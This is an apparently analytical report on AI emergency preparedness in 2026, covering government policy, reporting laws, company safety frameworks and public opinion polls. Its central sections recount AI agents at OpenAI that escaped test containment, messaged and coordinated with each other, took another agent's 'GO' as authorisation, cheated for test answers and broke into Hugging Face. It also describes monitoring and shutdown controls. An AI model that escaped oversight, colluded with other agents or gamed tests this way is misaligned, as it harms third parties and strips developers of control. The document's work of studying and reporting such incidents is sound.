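The US government's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview in April showed the limits of improvising. IFP, an American think tank, reports that the White House hastily set up a task force across several agencies, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the model's release, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for defending power grids and other essential systems, still had no access to it. The Treasury could gather the bankers quickly because it already knew whom to call, but nobody had arranged in advance for the right agency to get access to a powerful model.

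Mengesha and colleagues offer some tentative support for this reading. They judged that 12 of the 13 government abilities they rated would generally need preparation before a crisis. Improvisation seems to work better for the early steps, such as bringing people together or ordering a company to stop, than for anything that takes equipment, expertise or access.

#### Promises and bills in the United States

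On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". In early November, ABC News noted that his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies will have to choose their auditors up to a month before they know the standards. This is awkward but defensible, since auditors need time to learn how a company works. The bigger weakness is that no law requires the companies to meet the December deadline.

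Congress could change that. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. They differ in what else they would do:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
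- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties by acting in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow.

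The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with internal deployment, because evaluators inside a company could see models before release. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would begin in mid-2028. At METR's recent doubling time of four months, the length of task that models can complete would grow about 23-fold over those 18 months.

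#### What Europe can enforce, and what Britain plans

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones have to test them, reduce any serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

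These powers are clearer than any the US government has, and companies can read the rules in advance, but there are two large gaps. First, the Act mostly does not cover the research and testing a company does before it puts a model on the market, which is when the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped. Second, an order to withdraw a model from Europe would not stop its developer from running it in Texas.

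Britain is putting diplomacy before legislation. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His government will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

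Burnham indicated that such principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This makes some sense, because Britain on its own cannot control models built in California or Hangzhou. But the AI Security Institute will meanwhile need companies' consent to test their models. If a company refused, the institute would be unable to test that company's models, despite having some of the best testers in the world.

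### The break-in that OpenAI may not have had to report

Even a government with strong powers cannot respond to a failure that nobody reports. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI revealed five days later that the attack had come from agents it was testing internally. Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to tell anyone.

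California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that make frontier developers report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term identically. California's law has been in force since January 2026, while New York's applies only from January 2027. The definition covers four kinds of incident:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
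- A catastrophic risk comes about, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under certain conditions.

The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the item on deception could apply. It has several conditions, and an incident has to meet all of them:

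| What the law requires | Why the break-in might count | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers | They may just have used every available means, and no public evidence shows that they tried to hide it |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, and did not design the test to provoke an attack on a real company | It did happen during an evaluation, and the evaluation was of hacking |
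| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a real attack, apparently without instructions to do so | The damage was limited, and most improvements in AI add something to the risk |

Arnold and Llerena think the condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The break-in was far less serious than the deaths or enormous losses that legislators had in mind.

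California's law leaves more room for disagreement than the article suggests. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists ways a model might contribute to harm on that scale, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, though on a small scale. A regulator could reasonably argue that this demonstrated increased risk and OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably disagree, but a company makes that judgement before any regulator hears of the incident.

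The reporting conditions are also circular. An official couldn't tell whether the agents deceived OpenAI, or how much more dangerous they were than earlier models, without the details that a report is supposed to supply.

If a report had been compulsory, it would have needed little more than the date and a brief summary. It might have left out how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long they were loose before anyone noticed, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. Other companies need those facts to decide how to respond. They should check their own settings if the agents escaped through a badly configured environment, but if the agents defeated strong safeguards, companies may need to stop running similar tests until they have better ones.

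The public found out fairly quickly, which is some evidence that voluntary disclosure can work. But Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI came forward. If the agents had escaped and spent a week on rented computers without breaking into anyone's systems, there would have been no victim to report it.

### Plans for an AI emergency

A report also has to reach somebody who knows what to do with it. Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining that an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers in a data centre. A government would need to know who would detect the escape, which agency would take charge, whom to consult, and what law would let it order the data centre's owner to shut the machines down. The government can work out these answers now, without knowing how likely such an escape is.

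#### How Britain's risk assessment treats AI

Britain is a good test because it plans for emergencies more systematically than most countries. Officials rank dangers by likelihood and impact in a confidential National Security Risk Assessment and publish a version of it as the National Risk Register. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year.

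The likelihood rule is unlikely to exclude much. A 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe over the next century, spread evenly, is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 100 times the cut-off. But officials first have to agree on a figure, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that there is no sound way to choose one. Officials cannot apply the rule without a probability, so it works badly for dangers that have never happened.

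The two-year limit is stranger, because training specialists and passing laws can easily take longer than that, so a risk could enter the assessment too late for anyone to prepare properly. By late 2026, the shortest forecasts had moved within the limit. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. Officials who find that forecast plausible can no longer leave such AI out of the assessment on the grounds that it is too far off.

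These cut-offs may also be out of date, because Mengesha and colleagues took them from sources published in 2018 and 2021, and the government has since changed its method. The 2023 register covered the next five years for accidents and natural hazards and the next two for malicious attacks. A model that escapes during a test falls somewhere between an accident and an attack, so it isn't clear which period officials would use.

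The British government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure that gradually makes society more vulnerable. Acute risks are sudden events, such as floods or terrorist attacks, that call for an emergency response. "Chronic" is a reasonable description of AI's effects on jobs or public trust, but not of an AI agent that suddenly escapes human control. The flu plan that Britain abandoned in 2020 failed in a similar way, because officials had taken the danger seriously but prepared for the wrong version of it.

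The National Capabilities Assessment examines how well the government could respond to emergencies in general, without first ranking their causes. In 2026 it covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities, and for the first time a red team, whose job is to look for weaknesses, challenged the results. In June the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five ways the next few years might go but does not list what the government would need to be able to do in each.

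Mengesha and colleagues found no public body with the job of connecting the two. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which could assign that job.

#### American planning since 2024

In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues examined how well the US federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three possible emergencies: a powerful AI system escapes human control, a foreign attacker steals a powerful model's weights, or people get around a public model's safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons. They identified gaps that they thought better emergency planning could fill.

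*The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning*, a RAND paper by Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues, appeared in October 2025, fifteen months after Wasil and colleagues published their paper. Its title suggests that such planning was still at an early stage, since researchers were still arguing for the need to do it.

Some things have improved since 2024. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government's cyberattack response plans to take account of AI. California now has a narrow legal channel for reporting incidents. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, so at least one senior official is now explicitly responsible for the subject. ABC News reports that Trump has also asked his scientific advisers for a report on AI's risks.

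Officials have also gained experience from dealing with the release of Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, and this should help them respond better to a more serious incident. But governments benefit from that experience only if those officials stay, and CAISSI has lost two directors since April.

The government's role is still the least clearly defined part of emergency planning. Company safety frameworks specify what a developer will do when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, and reporting laws specify what the developer must tell officials. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies how the state would verify a warning, compel a company to act or contain a model that had already escaped. A developer could therefore follow every rule and promptly send an accurate report to an office with no technical staff to check it and no authority to order a shutdown.

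## Whether companies' own safeguards hold

For weeks or months before a model is released, its developer may be the only one able to notice that it is dangerous. Society's readiness for such a model therefore depends a good deal on the developer's.

### How a safety framework works

A company that finds a dangerous ability just before a launch has a strong incentive to decide that the ability isn't so dangerous. A safety framework is meant to settle the question beforehand. The company sets a threshold, tests each new model against it, and promises a particular response if a model crosses it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, an early guide to the idea, says that a company should be prepared to pause if the promised protections are not in place. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies also tend to promise tests thorough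 enough not to underestimate a model's abilities.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for computer security. A model reaches it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached this level, and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first of its kind, and said that the model needed stronger safeguards. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same rating and is on the market, so in practice the threshold raised the standard of protection but did not prevent a release.

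The company decides most of this for itself. People can read "many" and "well-protected" differently because neither term is a number. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, AI safety experts thought it showed that the models had already reached the Critical level. OpenAI still counts Astra, which took no part in the attack, as its first Critical model. The wording supports either view, since Hugging Face is one company and not many.

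A similar argument arose in February, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says it was clarifying ambiguous language in its own framework. A safety commitment constrains a company less if the company can also decide what the commitment meant.

The timing of safeguards is a larger weakness. METR, a testing group, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that checks before release do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. It pointed out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens have to take strong precautions long before they have a product to sell. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, covers models the company has released, but internal ones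 only "in some cases". OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included internal practices that went beyond what the law requires.

### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies' precautions twice a year. For the summer edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points). One area, existential safety, covers companies' plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people.

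| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The index is inconsistent in places. OpenAI's overall grade is a C+ in the text but a C in the tables. The C is probably right, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 needed for a C+. The summary says that no company exceeds a C− on existential safety, which is true but makes the companies look better than their grades, since the best in every table is a D+. The reviewers found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" for very advanced AI, and ranked them above the others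 mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger limit. Anthropic had replaced its promise with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves less carefully.

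The defence, which Amodei gives, is that other companies would carry on regardless. But if every company will stop only when the others do, they can all carry on indefinitely without breaking a promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have each endorsed the option of a wider pause, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries stop at the same time and can verify that the others have stopped. None has specified what would trigger the pause or who would decide when to end it.

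Only five of the nine companies have published a framework, and the thresholds in these frameworks are rarely numerical. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews serious risks. Google DeepMind has not made clear who could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has thresholds but no procedure linking them to release decisions.

Internal use was a weak point even at the companies with the best grades. OpenAI was the only one to disclose how outside testing related to internal use, and its outside testers had finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, five weeks before OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and then attacked Hugging Face.

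#### How far to trust the grades

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, runs the petition to prohibit superintelligence, and the index gives companies credit for endorsing that petition and for answering the institute's own survey. These are two of ten indicators in one of six areas. If the reviewers gave all ten the same weight, the two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.14 points. That could explain why Z.ai, which answered the survey, came 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not, but it is too little to explain the 0.69-point gap between Google DeepMind and Meta.

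However, each reviewer decided what to weigh most heavily, not all of them graded every area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A C could therefore mean that every reviewer thought a company mediocre, or that some thought it good and others terrible. Some reviewers also hold strong views. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, for example, called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. A more optimistic panel might have given higher grades throughout, though it would probably have ranked the companies in much the same order.

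The index's most serious limitation is that it relies on what companies publish or choose to say. The institute admits that it cannot verify their claims and often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, so a careless company that publishes a lot could outscore a careful but secretive one. Outsiders also could not see how securely companies ran their own tests. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company tested for so many dangers, and soon afterwards one of those tests got out of control. The grade may still have been right, since a company that tests more for hacking ability has more tests that can go wrong. But it was a poor guide to what happened next, as was America's first place for pandemic preparedness in 2019.

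### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. Agents running on these models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

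| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal service |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
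| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads staff to the agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in it |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien date the escape to around 9 July and OpenAI's discovery to 18 or 19 July. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose agents were carrying it out. Covino and colleagues call the incident the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and attacking it from start to finish against its developer's intentions.

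#### The warnings OpenAI missed

The alert on 19 July came 54 days after an agent first reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and getting online in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how significant this was. They treated the outage as an ordinary security problem, closed the holes they found and restarted the tests. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the agents' messages, but within days the agents found another way to leave them. OpenAI accepts that some early signs should have triggered a faster response. It emerged in September that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June.

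The test's design made the agents more likely to go too far. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and some tried increasingly risky methods. Most had already found the right answers by cheating, but they had read a public description of the test and concluded that they would also have to show they had reached the answers properly. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

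Many of the agents worked together, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems, and stopped. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

This supports part of MIRI's argument. Nobody told the agents to collect passwords or take control of other people's computers, but they did so because both are useful for almost any task, including passing an exam. There is much less evidence of a single hidden aim, since the agents argued, got in each other's way and sometimes refused. Their behaviour also depended heavily on their circumstances. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT could make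 a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. But a company running enormous numbers of agents would still see some attacks.

OpenAI already used AI monitors to catch this sort of behavior by reading what models write as they reason. It ran them on many of its largest training runs and most internal programming work, but not on these hacking tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is plausible but not a demanding test, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring since the attack and knew what it was looking for. The company had also removed some of its protections from the tests most likely to provoke an attack.

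#### The defenders' AI was more restricted than the attackers'

While OpenAI's agents ran with reduced safeguards, Hugging Face's defenders found that the safeguards on leading commercial models hindered their work. Models that refuse to help with hacking may also refuse to help analyse a hack because they may be unable to tell the two requests apart, just as they cannot tell an honest marketing email from phishing. The defenders used their own open-source models instead, and had begun containing the damage and reconstructing the attack by the time OpenAI's team contacted them, according to OpenAI's first public account (OpenAI (2026)).

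OpenAI then gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for trusted defenders. That may help with the next attack, but a hospital or power company would need such access before an attack. Covino and colleagues want the US government to arrange it for agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

#### How much OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the attack, and its first disclosure left a lot out. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins called the disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports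 that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences.

OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, 36 days after the first. It was unusually frank, describing the warnings OpenAI had missed and giving evidence that cheating had increased during training. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own investigation the same day. But five weeks is a long wait for other developers that may be running similar tests. Anthropic's models also got into outside systems during testing, after somebody accidentally gave them internet access, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

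### What OpenAI did next

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the pause while staff experimented on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. When monitors detect a serious breach, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

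At about the same time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had at the end of July disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for computer security, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

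Senior people in different teams at OpenAI now look after different risks, and nobody disputes this, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The change could be an improvement, because specialists who work alongside engineers may find it easier to get problems fixed. But the Hugging Face attack grew out of a failure to connect what one team had seen with what another was investigating, which is a reason to want somebody responsible for all of the risks. OpenAI's record does not help its case, since it had already dissolved two safety teams, and it broke up a third group, on the company's mission, earlier in 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

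TNW suggested judging the new arrangement by whether OpenAI announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. The next pause came within weeks, and OpenAI announced it. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and abandoned that model's training run.

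In July, OpenAI had taken eleven days to notice that agents were back on the internet. Noticing in fifteen minutes is about a thousand times faster, though catching one model is easier than working out what many have done. By then, the safeguards were weaker at stopping an escape than at detecting it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a repair for that too. A central system called Control Room can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and output from the most capable research models also stops if Control Room itself breaks down. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) lists several other measures:

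- OpenAI trains research models without live internet access, and has teams of its own models try to break out so that it can find the gaps first.
- Monitors cover all internal use of models with tools, and pause the work automatically if a research model reaches the internet.
- A model has to pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment, and another before its release to the public.
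- Employees can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

OpenAI did not claim that its test environments were impossible to escape.

### Whether this is failure or learning

OpenAI failed to prepare. Eighteen months before the attack, METR had warned that models could be dangerous during training and internal use, and Covino and colleagues cite media reports that someone had warned OpenAI specifically about its training methods. In November, California sued the company, alleging at least 80 escapes from test environments. The number does not show how serious the escapes were, but it makes it hard to see the Hugging Face attack as a freak accident.

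OpenAI also learned quickly, though doing so set back its research. It had done the same on a small scale before it disclosed its part in the attack. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI employees trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, then restored limited access. In a few months, the company went from missing an escape for days to catching one in minutes, an improvement few government agencies could match.

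However, most of these repairs came after something had gone wrong. The 35-second shutdown fixes the fault that appeared in September, but it would not have helped in May, when people saw the warning signs and nobody gave an order to stop. OpenAI has written clearer rules on who must report a problem and who can halt a run, but outsiders cannot yet tell how well people follow them. Learning from failures works while they are survivable, and MIRI objects that the most important one may not be. Better evidence of readiness would be a record of how many gaps OpenAI's own teams found and closed before an escaping model used them.

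OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of each large training run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI.

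Other companies also don't have to apply the lessons one company learns. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If the gap measured by Britain's AI Security Institute still holds, by about February 2027 anyone will be able to download a model roughly as good at hacking as July's attackers. Three of the nine companies in the index failed outright, and four had no published framework. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers to secure their systems. That requirement would be easier for OpenAI to meet than for its rivals, now that it has done much of the work, but it is still sensible. The auditors due under the White House accord could at least check what the six companies that accepted the deadline say about themselves.

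### When the exposed company only uses AI

Safety frameworks apply to companies that build advanced models, but most of the companies that AI could expose to an attack only use those models. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

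The AI tool involved in the theft belonged to Binance, not the attacker. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that this tool was the only new element in the theft. The other steps did not need AI.

If Segal is right, limiting what models will do for criminals would not have prevented the theft. A company that gives an AI tool access to its systems has to consider whose instructions the tool will follow. In July, one of OpenAI's agents set aside its objections because another agent had posted "GO". OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Until that works reliably, a bank or exchange can protect itself in older ways, by limiting what the tool can reach and requiring a person to approve large transfers.

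## What the public knows and wants, and what better understanding would take

Preparing for AI depends on what ordinary people understand. Requiring a person to approve large transfers, for example, only helps if that person can recognise a fraud. Ordinary people also open phishing emails, elect the governments that write the rules, and decide whether to follow official advice in an emergency.

Polls about AI tend to mix up how concerned people are, what they know, which policies they prefer, and what they would do or give up to get those policies. Most of the recent polls are American. They show that the public is worried and wants rules, but knows little about how AI works and seldom treats it as a priority when voting.

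### How concerned people are

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the speed was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 per cent said it was too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

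That opinion seems to be stable. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, 63 per cent already said AI was advancing too quickly, before the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of extinction in September. Pew also let people say they were not sure, and 16 per cent did. With that option, only 19 per cent chose "about the right pace" and 2 per cent "too slowly", so many of the people who give those answers in other polls may not have a firm view.

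Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of 3,488 adults were mainly concerned in June 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and only 9 per cent were mainly excited. The overall share who were mainly concerned had already reached 52 per cent by 2023, and the main change since then has been among adults under 30, where it rose from 42 to 55 per cent.

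These answers are weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence, because the question is about daily life. Many people are probably thinking of their jobs: 71 per cent told Pew that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the US over the next 20 years. Americans are also unusually worried. When Pew asked its question in 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the US and Italy were mainly concerned, but only 16 per cent in South Korea. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy, observe that AI has not yet strongly polarised politics in advanced democracies.

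### What people know

*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed a quiz that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research gave to 2,301 American adults in August 2025.

| Question | Best answer | Chose it | Most popular mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions in text | 86% | They play video games, or control robots (5% each) |
| How does AI learn to write? | From huge amounts of text | 39% | Programmers wrote down rules (33%) |
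| What does it do when it answers? | Predicts which words come next | 28% | Looks up the exact answer in a database (45%) |
| What is a "hallucination"? | The AI makes something up | 51% | It creates images in its mind (21%) |

Frequent users were more likely than non-users to know how AI learns to write, but using chatbots did not seem to help with two other questions. Only 27 per cent of regular users knew that chatbots predict words, and users were slightly less likely than non-users to know what a hallucination is. Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers will trust those answers too much.

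The quiz tests textbook knowledge better than it tests readiness. Many chatbots now search the web before answering, so "looks it up" is sometimes partly right. "Predicts words" explains very little about an agent that can do a day's programming. Questions that use jargon also make people seem more ignorant than they are. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70 per cent of 1,503 Americans said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, a much larger share than could define "hallucination". Only 34 per cent of Americans could tell YouGov (2026) that "LLM" stands for "large language model", but people can use one sensibly without knowing that.

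Preparedness depends more on whether people know what AI can do and how fast that is changing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), people estimated when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The public's median answer was 2037. AI experts said 2030, and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions, said 2028.

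The three groups agreed much more closely about the near future. The public expected AI to manage three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and the other two groups expected about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. AI had passed the public's forecast and come close to the other two groups' forecasts with more than seven months left in the year.

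The public was also more pessimistic than the experts, with only 42 per cent expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts. Much of the public's worry is therefore not about superintelligence arriving soon. People may think AI is moving too fast and still expect slower progress than specialists do. Someone who expects AI to complete eight-hour tasks in 2037 has less reason to object when a government spends four years on a law.

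Americans are also unsure who is ahead in AI. In June 2026, 36 per cent told Pew Research Center (2026) that China was more advanced, 12 per cent said the US was, and a third did not know. The best models are American, and the MIRI researchers who want a treaty put China's leading companies about six months behind. President Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would gain an advantage, which voters can't judge well without knowing who is ahead now.

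### How the alternatives change the answer

Several polls seem to show majorities against building superintelligence. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports a late-September survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a communications firm. In the survey, 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than people at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports even wider support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development rather than stop it.

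A pair of questions from a June 2026 poll helps explain the difference. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI safety, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two policies at a time. One policy was a ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice | Ban | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
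| A ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Campaigners could accurately quote either figure for the ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63 per cent more as a rejection of having no rules than as a call for prohibition. Support for a ban on local data centres also fell, from 57 to 38 per cent, when the alternative included safeguards.

This is probably right, but the second choice was also too easy to choose. It described standards that would prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control, and anyone who believed such standards would work had little reason to want a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they would work, but the question was worded as if they would. The "no regulation" option was also unfair, because it made users responsible for anything illegal, a position more extreme than many opponents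 of new AI laws would accept.

In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This condition is close to the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but a supporter of a ban and an engineer who thinks control is nearly solved could both agree with it. Polls that ask people whether they agree with a sensible precaution usually find that many do, especially when the question mentions no drawback.

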